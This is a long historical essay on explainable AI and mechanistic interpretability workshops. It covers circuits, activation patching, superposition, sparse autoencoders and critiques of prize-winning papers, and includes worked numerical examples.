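NeurIPS had two workshops in December. "Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" was about tracing a large model's behavior to its training data, its internal components, or choices in its design. Its work on components was close to mechanistic interpretability. "XAI in Action" was about applications of explainable AI.

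| Workshop | Conference | Angle | Editions, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and criticism of explainable AI | ICML 2021 | definitions, limits, evaluation | 1 |
| Interpretable machine learning in healthcare | ICML 2021, 2022, 2023 | medicine | 3 |
| Algorithmic recourse | ICML 2021 | people affected by decisions | 1 |
| Debugging and diagnosis | NeurIPS 2021 | developers | 1 |
| Counterfactuals (borderline) | ICML 2023 | "what if" reasoning | 1 |
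| Attributing Model Behavior at Scale | NeurIPS 2023 | training data, components, design | 1 |
| XAI in Action | NeurIPS 2023 | applications | 1 |

### XAI in Action

XAI in Action took place on 16 December 2023 in New Orleans. Five of its ten organizers worked at Bosch. The organizers concentrated on applications, but they invited work on healthcare, law, natural science, auditing and language, which made the workshop nearly as broad as WHI. The speakers included Adebayo, LIME co-inventor Sameer Singh and SHAP co-inventor Su-In Lee.

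In its *Call for Papers*, XAI in Action offered a separate track for software demonstrations and welcomed reports of failure. It also required every author to explain why the problem needed explainability and what would have been wrong with a method that lacked it. Lipton had complained in 2017 that researchers seldom asked what purpose their algorithms served, a question this requirement made authors try to answer.

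Suraj Srinivas, one of the organizers and then at Harvard, recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) that the top conferences were publishing plenty of explanation methods. Authors justified these methods by pointing to high-stakes uses or users' trust, but he and his colleagues saw very few real demonstrations. They wanted to give such demonstrations an audience, and "were surprised by how few applications papers were submitted". He gives no numbers, and he was writing more than two years later to promote a position paper that criticizes the field for producing too many methods. But the posters at XXAI in 2020 had also been nearly all methods, and he and his co-authors later found the same pattern in a survey of papers at the main conferences.

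Srinivas's favorite among the few exceptions was a paper on manufacturing solar cells. He doesn't give its title, but it is evidently the one Lukas Klein and eight colleagues presented in a contributed talk. They studied perovskites, crystalline materials that turn light into electricity and that factories could apply cheaply as thin films. Engineers could not explain why the quality of large films varies, so they had been improving the process by trial and error. A camera can record how the film glows while it forms, but the videos contain far too much data for a person to analyze. Klein and colleagues trained networks to predict from these videos how well the finished cell would perform. They then used explanation methods to find which parts of the process the predictions depended on, and based recommendations for making the films on the results.

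This case may have succeeded because of how it differs from the hospital's. A manufacturer can measure a finished cell, so it has little use for the prediction alone and needs the explanation. The explanation could still be wrong in the way the asthma rule was, since a pattern in the recordings may accompany good cells without causing them. But engineers can test a recommendation by making another batch of film, and a bad batch only wastes some material. They can therefore easily meet both LeCun's demand for trials and Caruana's demand for understanding.

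It is less clear why so little work of this kind arrived. Srinivas and his colleagues wondered whether the impressive applications were hidden inside companies or in other fields, so they surveyed explainability researchers in universities and industry. The respondents were somewhat optimistic about their tools, but they used them in improvised ways and couldn't measure the benefit. That is evidence against a large hidden stock of successes, though the survey may have missed people who apply explanations in a factory and don't think of themselves as explainability researchers. Klein and colleagues published their full study in *Advanced Materials*, which a survey of machine-learning papers would not cover.

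Applied authors also had other workshops to choose from. XAI-FIN (2023), the third workshop on explainable AI in finance, met in New York three weeks before XAI in Action, and its submission deadline was only four days after XAI in Action's. A paper explaining a bank's loan decisions would probably have reached more bankers there.

### BlackboxNLP and the work on language models

Researchers who wanted to know what happens inside language models already had a regular workshop elsewhere. BlackboxNLP began in 2018 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing (NLP), and has met every year since, nearly always at EMNLP. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) is for the ninth edition, in Budapest at the end of October. The workshop was large from the start, with first proceedings of more than 350 pages in a year when WHI's contained 17 papers.

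Its contributors also tended to study what a network had learned about language, whereas those at WHI were more concerned with whether someone such as a doctor could follow a prediction. For example, they might ask whether a network's activations record that the subject of a sentence is plural. A common method is probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

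At the 2023 edition, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg presented a paper on a network that other researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. Simple probes had worked poorly at detecting whether a piece was black or white. Nanda and colleagues found that such probes worked well at detecting whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they changed the activations to flip a piece from one side to the other, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This mechanistic interpretability work appeared seven months before ICML held a workshop devoted to the subject.

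The division was not strict. At the NeurIPS debugging workshop in 2021, Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov, who is now one of BlackboxNLP's organizers, presented work on controlling BERT, a widely used language model, through individual units. But BlackboxNLP had a practical advantage over the workshops at ICML and NeurIPS. It lets authors submit either a short non-archival abstract or a full paper that counts as a formal publication, which gives doctoral students who need publications a reason to send finished work there.

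BlackboxNLP's organizers have also remained concerned with faithfulness. For 2026 they added a special track for papers that try to reproduce established results. They cite evidence that popular analysis methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues found for saliency maps in 2018.

### Why no general series returned

Program committees may have rejected proposals for a general workshop, but neither conference publishes rejected proposals. ICML required proposers to list similar events held at ICML and NeurIPS in the previous one or two years, so a team proposing a general workshop for 2022 would have had to explain what it added to the four held in 2021. This might have discouraged some teams. ICML did still accept recurring workshops, including the eighth workshop on automated machine learning in 2021.

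WHI's organizers had not left the field. Been Kim and Adrian Weller both had work at XAI in Action, as did Caruana. But Weller was organizing workshops on other subjects by then, including one on human-machine teams at ICML in 2022, and nobody took over WHI. The teams behind the theory workshop, the debugging workshop and XAI in Action had no member in common. By contrast, Yuyin Zhou, Xiaoxiao Li and Yifan Peng helped organize all three healthcare workshops. A series seems to need a few people willing to write the proposal again every year. When the core team of XAI in Action returned to NeurIPS in 2024, they chose a narrower subject, inherently interpretable models.

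The workshops listed here were specialized, as were others outside ICML and NeurIPS. Besides the finance series, there was iMIMIC, an interpretability workshop at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI. The organizers of a yearly CHI workshop on human-centered explainable AI counted more than 350 participants over its first three editions, from 2021 to 2023. That workshop gave user studies, which had been rare at WHI, a regular venue.

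These outside meetings probably drew away some people who would have come to a general workshop, but they can't be the whole explanation. BlackboxNLP was already running while WHI still met, and medical researchers kept a workshop at ICML even though they also had one at MICCAI. A growing number of mechanistic interpretability researchers did without workshops and published mostly online.

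## How mechanistic interpretability grew outside the conferences, 2020–2024

Much of this online work grew out of a series of articles in Distill, a web journal known for its interactive diagrams. The first appeared in March 2020, with an invitation to join the project through a public chat channel. Distill presented the series as early-stage research, in a format somewhere between "a Twitter thread, an academic workshop, and a book of collected essays". The series came mainly from the interpretability team that Chris Olah had started at OpenAI.

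### Circuits in an image network

The team studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its neurons are units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on the result if it is positive. It has about 10,000 of them, few enough for a group to examine one by one. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims that it called speculative. The first was that networks are built from features, which are understandable properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons and often just one neuron. The second was that weights connect features into circuits that people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

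Their best evidence concerned neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When the team generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images showed curves. Photographs that excited it strongly contained curves at the right angle, and when the team rotated these photographs, the neuron stopped responding and the one for the neighboring angle responded instead. Each neuron received positive weights from simpler curve detectors along the arc it detected, and negative weights from detectors facing the opposite way. The team then set all the weights by hand according to this understanding, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. No saliency map had passed a test like this, which an explanation that left out something important would have failed.

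Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The evidence for the third claim was anecdotal in 2020. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence if a feature first seen in artificial networks later turned up in brains. This happened in 2023 with neurons that detect a change from coarse to fine texture, as the organizers of the 2024 ICML workshop noted. The finding is good evidence for simple visual features, but little evidence that whole circuits recur.

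### From images to language

Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, and in December of that year began a second series, Transformer Circuits, about the type of network behind modern language models. In the first article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain current safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate those of "powerful future models that have not yet been built".

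A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, compute

output for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list for token j, Aᵢⱼ is how much token i draws on token j, and W_O and W_V are weights that determine what information moves. An analyst can therefore study where a head looks separately from what it copies.

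In small models, the team found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. In the sequence "A B A", a head in one layer records which token came before each token. A head in a later layer then attends to the token that followed the earlier "A", which is "B", and raises its score as the next token. The team called this later head an induction head.

The models had at most two layers and no layers of neurons, while GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96 layers and many neurons. The team called its lack of progress on neurons a major weakness. A follow-up in 2022 found induction heads in much larger models. These heads remain a standard example, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that they are only one step on the path from input to output.

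### Finding a circuit by copying activations

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt traced a longer path through GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary".

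Their main tool was activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. With invented scores, it works like this:

1. Choose a measure. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the measure is Mary's score minus John's. Suppose it is 3, which means that the model considers "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John".
2. Run the model on a similar sentence that lacks the clue, for example one with three different names, and save all the activations. Nothing in this sentence favors one of the first two names, so its activations carry no information about who is repeated.
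3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one head with its saved output from the other sentence, and let the model finish.
4. Compare. If the measure falls from 3 to 1, that head carried about two thirds of the preference for "Mary". If it stays at 3, the head seems not to matter.
5. Repeat for every head, then work backward. Patch only what an earlier head passes to one important later head, to find out where the later head gets its information.

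Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to later heads, steering them away from "John" so that they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over many sentences. The circuit alone kept about 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

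They also ran into the problem from the hospital example, where blanking out either of two entries changed nothing because the other was enough. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had done little until then started copying it instead. An analyst who patches one head at a time can therefore miss heads that matter.

The circuit was an impressive result for 2022, and researchers have since used it to test new methods. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a larger GPT-2 uses much of the same circuit for a different task, naming the colors of objects, which suggests that the circuit is not specific to one type of sentence. The 87 percent score has held up less well. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that such scores can change considerably with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to replace a head's output with an average or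 with its output on another sentence.

Patching larger combinations of activations led to a dispute, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a direction that plays no part in the model's normal work, creating the illusion that researchers have found the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects arise naturally from how models arrange information and can be informative about that arrangement. A patch that changes the output therefore shows that an activation can affect the answer, but further tests are needed to determine whether it normally does.

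### Superposition in two dimensions

Patching locates a computation but doesn't show what the activations mean, and polysemantic neurons made that hard to work out. Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 why such neurons exist, after finding a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars. In the next layer, the network spread this feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, this could save neurons while still letting the network distinguish the two later. They called it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, or separate activations.

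Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on purpose. They made up data with five features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their network had to squeeze these five numbers, x, into two activations, h, and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a 2 × 5 table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of five constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimized the squared differences between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features that the researchers had declared important.

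When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU step, it never stored more than two features.

Suppose a small part of the hospital's network has two activations to track five rare conditions: pregnancy, hemophilia, epilepsy, kidney dialysis and an organ transplant. The arrows are 72 degrees apart in that order, each 1.20 long, and every constant in b is −0.45.

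| Patient has | Activations | Network recovers |
|---|---|---|
| pregnancy | (1.20, 0) | pregnancy 1.00 |
| hemophilia | (0.37, 1.14) | hemophilia 1.00 |
| epilepsy | (−0.97, 0.71) | epilepsy 1.00 |
| pregnancy and epilepsy | (0.23, 0.71) | hemophilia 0.45 |

In the first row, pregnancy gets a raw score of 1.45, and its neighbors on the pentagon, hemophilia and the transplant, get 0.45 each. The constant subtracts 0.45 from every score, and ReLU sets the negative scores of the other two to zero. In the last row, the arrows for pregnancy and epilepsy add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly toward hemophilia, so the network reports hemophilia, which the patient doesn't have.

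This trade-off is worthwhile only if such combinations are rare. If each condition affects one patient in 100, independently of the others, then about one in 50 patients with any of the conditions has more than one. If each affected half the patients, four out of five patients would have at least two, and the network would do better to store two conditions properly.

The example also shows why looking at single activations fails. The second activation is high for both hemophilia and epilepsy, so an analyst who looks only at it sees a polysemantic neuron.

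Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in toy models, but wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from these models to real networks. Most mechanistic researchers came to treat superposition as the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons. Later work has made parts of this account less certain. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks can store sequences in ways that don't correspond to directions, and a forum post, *Alternative Models of Superposition*, presented toy models in which two assumptions people had drawn from the original don't hold.

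### Sparse autoencoders

If a network's activations are sums of a few arrows out of many, an analyst could try to recover the arrows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that does this. For the activations h, it computes a strength fᵢ for each entry in a large dictionary, using f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where W_e and b_e are weights and constants of its own. It then rebuilds the activations as

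ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, an arrow of length 1, and c is a constant. Training on many recorded activations looks for the weights and directions that minimize

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second penalizes every nonzero entry, and λ sets how strong that penalty is. The SAE gets no information about what the features should be.

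Take the patient with hemophilia, whose activations are (0.37, 1.14), and let λ be 0.1 and c be zero. Several explanations rebuild the activations equally well, but they differ in price:

| Entries in use | Strengths | Rebuilding error | Charge | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two activations themselves | 0.37 and 1.14 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| pregnancy and epilepsy | 1.95 and 1.95 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
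| hemophilia | 1.20 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| hemophilia, slightly weaker | 1.15 | 0.003 | 0.115 | 0.118 |

Using hemophilia alone gives the lowest loss, and the same holds for patients with any other single condition, so training favors a dictionary with the five true directions. As the last row shows, the SAE also underestimates strength, because the loss penalizes it. Later versions changed the formula to correct this.

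The SAE can also be wrong. For the pregnant patient with epilepsy, an entry for hemophilia at strength 0.74 rebuilds the activations exactly with a penalty of 0.074, compared with 0.241 for the true explanation. A low L therefore doesn't rule out a wrong explanation. Such coincidences should be rarer in networks with thousands of dimensions than on a pentagon, because those networks have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular arrows.

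In 2023 a team led by Hoagy Cunningham and another at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Anthropic's team broke down the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to name, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In May 2024 the company did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers forced it to a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. This was better evidence than the list of texts that activated the feature, because it showed that the feature affected the model's output.

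*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decades of research in neuroscience and signal processing. It also lists their failures. Some dictionary entries never activate, some duplicate others, and some split or absorb a concept that the analyst expected to find whole. Retraining an SAE from a different random start can give a different dictionary, which is a problem if the entries are supposed to be the network's own features. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that SAEs assume models store features as directions, and that confirming that each feature matters takes a resource-intensive intervention. By 2025 several prominent users had lost much of their enthusiasm for SAEs.

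### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 these methods had made mechanistic interpretability popular, and fewer people agreed on what it was. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both came from research on language processing, distinguished four uses of the term:

- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals.
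- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by people from a particular community, whatever their methods.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Setting the hospital network's "recently in hospital" activation to zero and watching the risk fall is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Training a probe to read that fact from the activations involves no intervention, so it is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Whether this probing work is mechanistic in the third sense depends on who trained the probe.

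Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly because of the failures of saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues had exposed in 2018. Shortly before he left Google, a senior colleague who had lost faith in the maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah was studying how weights implement algorithms, and he wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to take a second look.

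This distinction was clear in image research, where most interpretability work then consisted of saliency maps. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field, many of them regulars at BlackboxNLP, had already been studying activations, individual neurons and attention heads for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic research brought a new culture to the field more than new methods.

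Activation patching is their best example. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the 2021 article and became the field's best-known teacher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig's team studied gender bias in language models, and Atticus Geiger's team published at BlackboxNLP. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP who had worked with Vig, complained that a new paper ignored about five years of relevant research, and Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

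*Zoom In* did acknowledge that others had suggested versions of its first and third claims, and the article on toy models called superposition an old idea, related to others in mathematics and neuroscience. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, mechanistic researchers also argued that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into model behavior. This seems partly right. Earlier studies had described what individual heads attend to, while the work on induction heads explained how two attention heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves count it as an advance. I think the complaint is fair about probing and patching, where earlier papers had already used the methods and described some of their pitfalls, but weaker for circuits as detailed as the one Wang and colleagues traced.

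The groups also differed in their motives. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that both wanted to understand and improve the tools they used, but that many mechanistic researchers also belonged to a community worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their account is more convincing than that of *Unboxing the Black Box*, which describes AI safety as the groups' common goal. Charities linked to the community gave millions of dollars to mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that money, eager students and free pizza at student societies encouraged language researchers to adopt the "mechanistic" label. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. A few posts on the same forums argued that mechanistic research would do little to reduce the risk from advanced AI.

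The division has since narrowed. Saphra, Stella Biderman, Mor Geva and Sara Hooker are all co-authors of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Biderman and Geva took part in the first mechanistic workshop, and Hooker had tested feature attributions at WHI in 2018.

### Publishing without peer review

Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, in chat groups and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Many came from outside machine learning, and MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, became a common way into the field from 2021. They had little reason to learn the conventions of academic conferences. Some argued against publishing the research at all, because a better understanding of models might help others build dangerous ones.

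Olah's group had its own objections to journals. The journal Distill stopped accepting papers in July 2021 and explained why in an essay drafted by Olah and three others (Distill, 2021). Its volunteer editors were burned out, having spent 50 hours or more on some early submissions. They had to mentor authors and then judge them, and critics saw the editors' own articles in the journal as self-promotion. The editors concluded that authors should publish most papers themselves after asking colleagues for comments, because colleagues usually answer faster than reviewers and have no reason to act as gatekeepers.

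This way of working suited the subject, because a study of one family of neurons was too small and strange for a conference paper, and a PDF can't hold an interactive diagram. Researchers could post a result within days, and beginners could follow it up with free software and tutorials. Anthropic released videos alongside its first article on transformers. Nanda read through that article in a three-hour recording, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and pointed out which parts he thought did and didn't replicate. The organizers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop credited such materials with much of the field's growth.

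Working outside the conferences had roughly the drawbacks that Distill's editors had foreseen. They granted that peer review can catch errors, give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, and make groups at different institutions respond to each other's criticism, though they doubted that it did any of this efficiently. But a reviewer from BlackboxNLP would probably have pointed out the work from 2020 before a patching paper was published. Instead, Belinkov and others complained on social media afterward. Many language researchers, in turn, didn't read the forums and hardly knew that the mechanistic community existed.

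In 2023 the community began submitting papers to general machine-learning conferences. The indirect-object paper appeared at ICLR that year, as did a study in which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned modular addition. Nanda said that adapting his work for an academic audience took "a bunch of effort". On a panel at BlackboxNLP in December 2023, he acknowledged that few of these researchers submitted to language-processing conferences. One obstacle was a rule that restricted authors from posting papers online around the time of review, since these researchers posted their work online first. The association that runs those conferences dropped the rule in 2024. The mechanistic researchers held their own workshop at ICML the same year.

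## The first mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2024

The workshop took place on 27 July 2024 in Vienna, at the exhibition center that hosted ICML. Neel Nanda, one of its seven organizers, had announced it on the forums where the community shared its work. He called it the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability and saw it as a belated sign that academics were accepting the field.

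The organizers accepted 93 papers, compared with 17 at WHI in 2018. Their site gives no attendance figure, and there is little other evidence of how many people came. The papers filled two poster sessions, and people had to apply for a place at the evening social.

David Bau, who studies how to find and edit facts inside networks, gave the opening talk. Stella Biderman, Arthur Conmy, Atticus Geiger and Naomi Saphra held a panel discussion at midday, and the panel included one of the field's critics. Asma Ghandeharioun, whose Patchscopes method feeds an activation back into a language model so that the model describes it in words, spoke in the afternoon. Chris Olah gave the last talk remotely. Nanda had also announced Jacob Steinhardt as a speaker, but he was not on the final schedule.

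Nanda's claim is right about the name, since no earlier workshop at ICML or NeurIPS was called mechanistic. It is weaker about the subject, because BlackboxNLP had run since 2018 and came first if every study of a model's internals counts as mechanistic. BlackboxNLP had also published Geiger's early patching work and Nanda's own paper on the Othello network, which fit even the narrow definition requiring causal mechanisms. The Vienna workshop was the first organized by and for the community that uses the name. The organizers seem to have known that the history was longer. Their call for papers cites both older and newer patching work, and says they wanted to bring together separate threads of research in industry and academia that used slightly different notation and terminology.

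### What the organizers asked for

Submissions could be four or eight pages long, and reviewers did not know who had written them. The call for papers opened with how difficult it is to rely on poorly understood models when the stakes are high. Its list of topics also amounts to a frank account of the field's problems.

The organizers asked which of several metrics researchers should use to validate an interpretation, and whether popular techniques produced unnoticed illusions. Four years after the first circuits article, then, the field had no agreed way to tell a correct account of a mechanism from a wrong one. For an example of an illusion, the organizers cited a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to represent one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another.

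The organizers were particularly keen on work that used sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that activations are sparse combinations of features, which the organizers listed as an open question elsewhere in the call. They also asked whether circuits and features are "even the right way to think about models".

They also acknowledged that editing a model's internals often has unintended side effects, especially in larger models. A doctor using Caruana's additive model could change the asthma term without affecting the other terms, but nobody could yet guarantee such an isolated edit in a large network. They also complained in the call that the work depended on "slow, subjective and expensive human labor".

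The organizers welcomed rigorous negative results, which researchers otherwise have little reason to write up. If most people share only what worked, readers will overestimate the methods. The organizers also welcomed software, datasets and tutorials. The call for papers listed four packages for inspecting and modifying models' internals: TransformerLens, pyvene, nnsight and Penzai. Their overlap suggests that the groups that built them had worked largely separately.

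Critics said that the field studied cherry-picked, toy tasks, and the organizers' most demanding request was for real problems on which mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" against simpler methods such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further). Their examples were getting models to flatter users less and preventing prompts from tricking a model into breaking its rules.

Suppose the hospital wants its network to stop underestimating the risk to patients who are likely to die at home. One team traces the responsible circuit and edits it, while another adds the deaths to the records and fine-tunes the network. The comparison is fair if both teams get the same records and the same amount of time, and if both networks are tested on new patients, including those whose predictions were already right. The organizers probably had few wins of this kind to point to, since they were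 asking for them. Rudin had made a similar demand about black-box models in 2018.

The three prize papers dealt with how models represent concepts, how to interpret an activation, and whether published circuits have the properties claimed for them. None tested whether interpretability methods outperform baselines in a fair comparison.

### First prize: the geometry of concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model represents a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, and hierarchical relations, such as a dog being a kind of mammal. The paper won $1,000.

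They looked at the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, l. It also has a list g(y) for every word y that could come next, and it chooses by

P(y) ∝ exp(l · g(y))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Earlier work had found that concepts with natural opposites correspond to directions. For example, the arrow from "king" to "queen" marks the change from male to female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, so the team needed another way to define its arrow.

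They required that moving l along the animal arrow make animals more likely without changing anything else, including how the probability divides among the animals. Let the lists for three words be (1, 0.5) for "dog", (1, −0.5) for "parrot" and (0, 0) for "car", and let l start at (0, 0), so that each word has a probability of one third. Moving l by one unit along (1, 0) raises "dog" and "parrot" to 42 percent each and cuts "car" to 16 percent. "Dog" and "parrot" stay equally likely because (1, 0) is perpendicular to the arrow from "parrot" to "dog", which is (0, 1). In general, an arrow that raises all animals equally must be perpendicular to the differences among their lists. They proved that, on their definitions, a hierarchy of concepts must appear as perpendicular arrows.

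They also showed that the arrows for the members of a category form a simplex, the general term for shapes such as line segments, triangles and tetrahedra. The arrows for four kinds of animal form a tetrahedron, provided that for every mixture of the four, some text could lead the model to it.

According to Park and colleagues' workshop slides, they tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They estimated arrows for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and reported that the predictions held across the hierarchy. Before measuring angles, they rescaled the words' lists of numbers to vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.

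The whitening causes the problem. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on concepts that should not show this geometry. Words for joy were perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point away from each other. Categories of random objects formed simplices as neat as those of the animal categories, and so did animal categories when the word vectors were random numbers from an untrained model.

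Their explanation can be checked by hand. In a language with six words, a to f, each represented by an arrow with six coordinates, whitening can make the arrows exactly perpendicular, say with length 1. An invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its arrow is the average of theirs, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). The product of this arrow with the arrow for a is ⅓, and so is its product with itself. The difference is zero, so "blegg" is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to a, as the theory requires of animals and dogs, and the same would be true of any category.

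Gemma represents each word as a vector of 2,048 numbers and has many more than 2,048 words, so whitening can't make all the vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of 1/√2048, or about 0.02 (a right angle has a cosine of 0). Golechha and colleagues conclude that the results follow trivially from the whitening and the number of dimensions.

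In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map changes when what the network has learned is destroyed. The best paper of the 2024 workshop failed a similar test, at least if its right angles and simplices are taken as evidence of what the model learned. Park and colleagues nevertheless gave a talk on it at ICLR in 2025, an honor for the top 1.8 percent of submissions. The published version adds Meta's Llama 3 model and refers to polytopes (shapes with flat sides) where the workshop version referred to simplices.

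In that talk, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compared the similarities between the concepts' vectors with the distances between the same concepts in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control. This is better evidence than right angles, because there is no reason to expect invented categories to lie near each other in the way that real ones do.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give reasons to think that this part of the result is real but less remarkable. They started from the fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". For a small family tree of organisms, they fitted the strength of this tendency as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words, so each extra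 step cuts it to less than a third.

They could predict the geometry from this curve alone. Apart from a pattern common to all the words, the strongest pattern in the arrows should separate plants from animals, and weaker ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With seven words in the tree, the formula gives the first split a strength of about 2.7 and each of the others 1.8. They found this order in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, and again in Gemma 2B. Random lists would not produce this order, so the critique does not apply to this evidence. But word2vec has no mechanism for reasoning about kinds of things, and Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

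The method also handles only single-token concepts and only the model's final step, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. That paper looks at intermediate layers and at multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth, whom a model should place among baseball players.

### Second prize: reading an activation from its causes

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, wanted to know what information an activation contains without having to guess first. A probe can answer only the question that the researcher trained it on. Their idea was to collect the inputs that lead to nearly the same activation and see what these have in common. For an activation z, the set is

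{ x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where f(x) is the activation that the model computes for input x, D is a measure of distance and ε is a small threshold.

One activation in the hospital network is 1 when the record shows a recent stay or a discharge letter. Patients of all ages produce a 1, some with only the stay, some with only the letter and some with both. An analyst who reads through their records can conclude that the activation responds to either one and does not depend on age. She could not have learned this by blanking out entries one at a time.

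There are too many real inputs to list, so Huang and colleagues train a second network, the decoder, to propose inputs that might have led to a given activation. They then run each proposal through the original model and measure the distance between the resulting activation and the given one. This rules out bad proposals, but the decoder might miss a whole group of inputs that produce similar activations, and the analyst would then overestimate how much information the activation contains. In one case, they checked for this by listing all the inputs.

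Their clearest result concerns a two-layer model that they trained to add three-digit numbers, which it does with 98 percent accuracy. The samples showed that three attention heads collect the hundreds digits, while a fourth collects the tens digits to detect a carry into the hundreds place. The model does not consistently pass on a carry from the ones place. In 256 + 147, the tens digits add up to 9, but the carry from the ones place raises that to 10, so the answer should start with 4 instead of 3. Failure to pass on this carry accounted for every mistake the model made on the first digit. The team confirmed the route of the information by patching.

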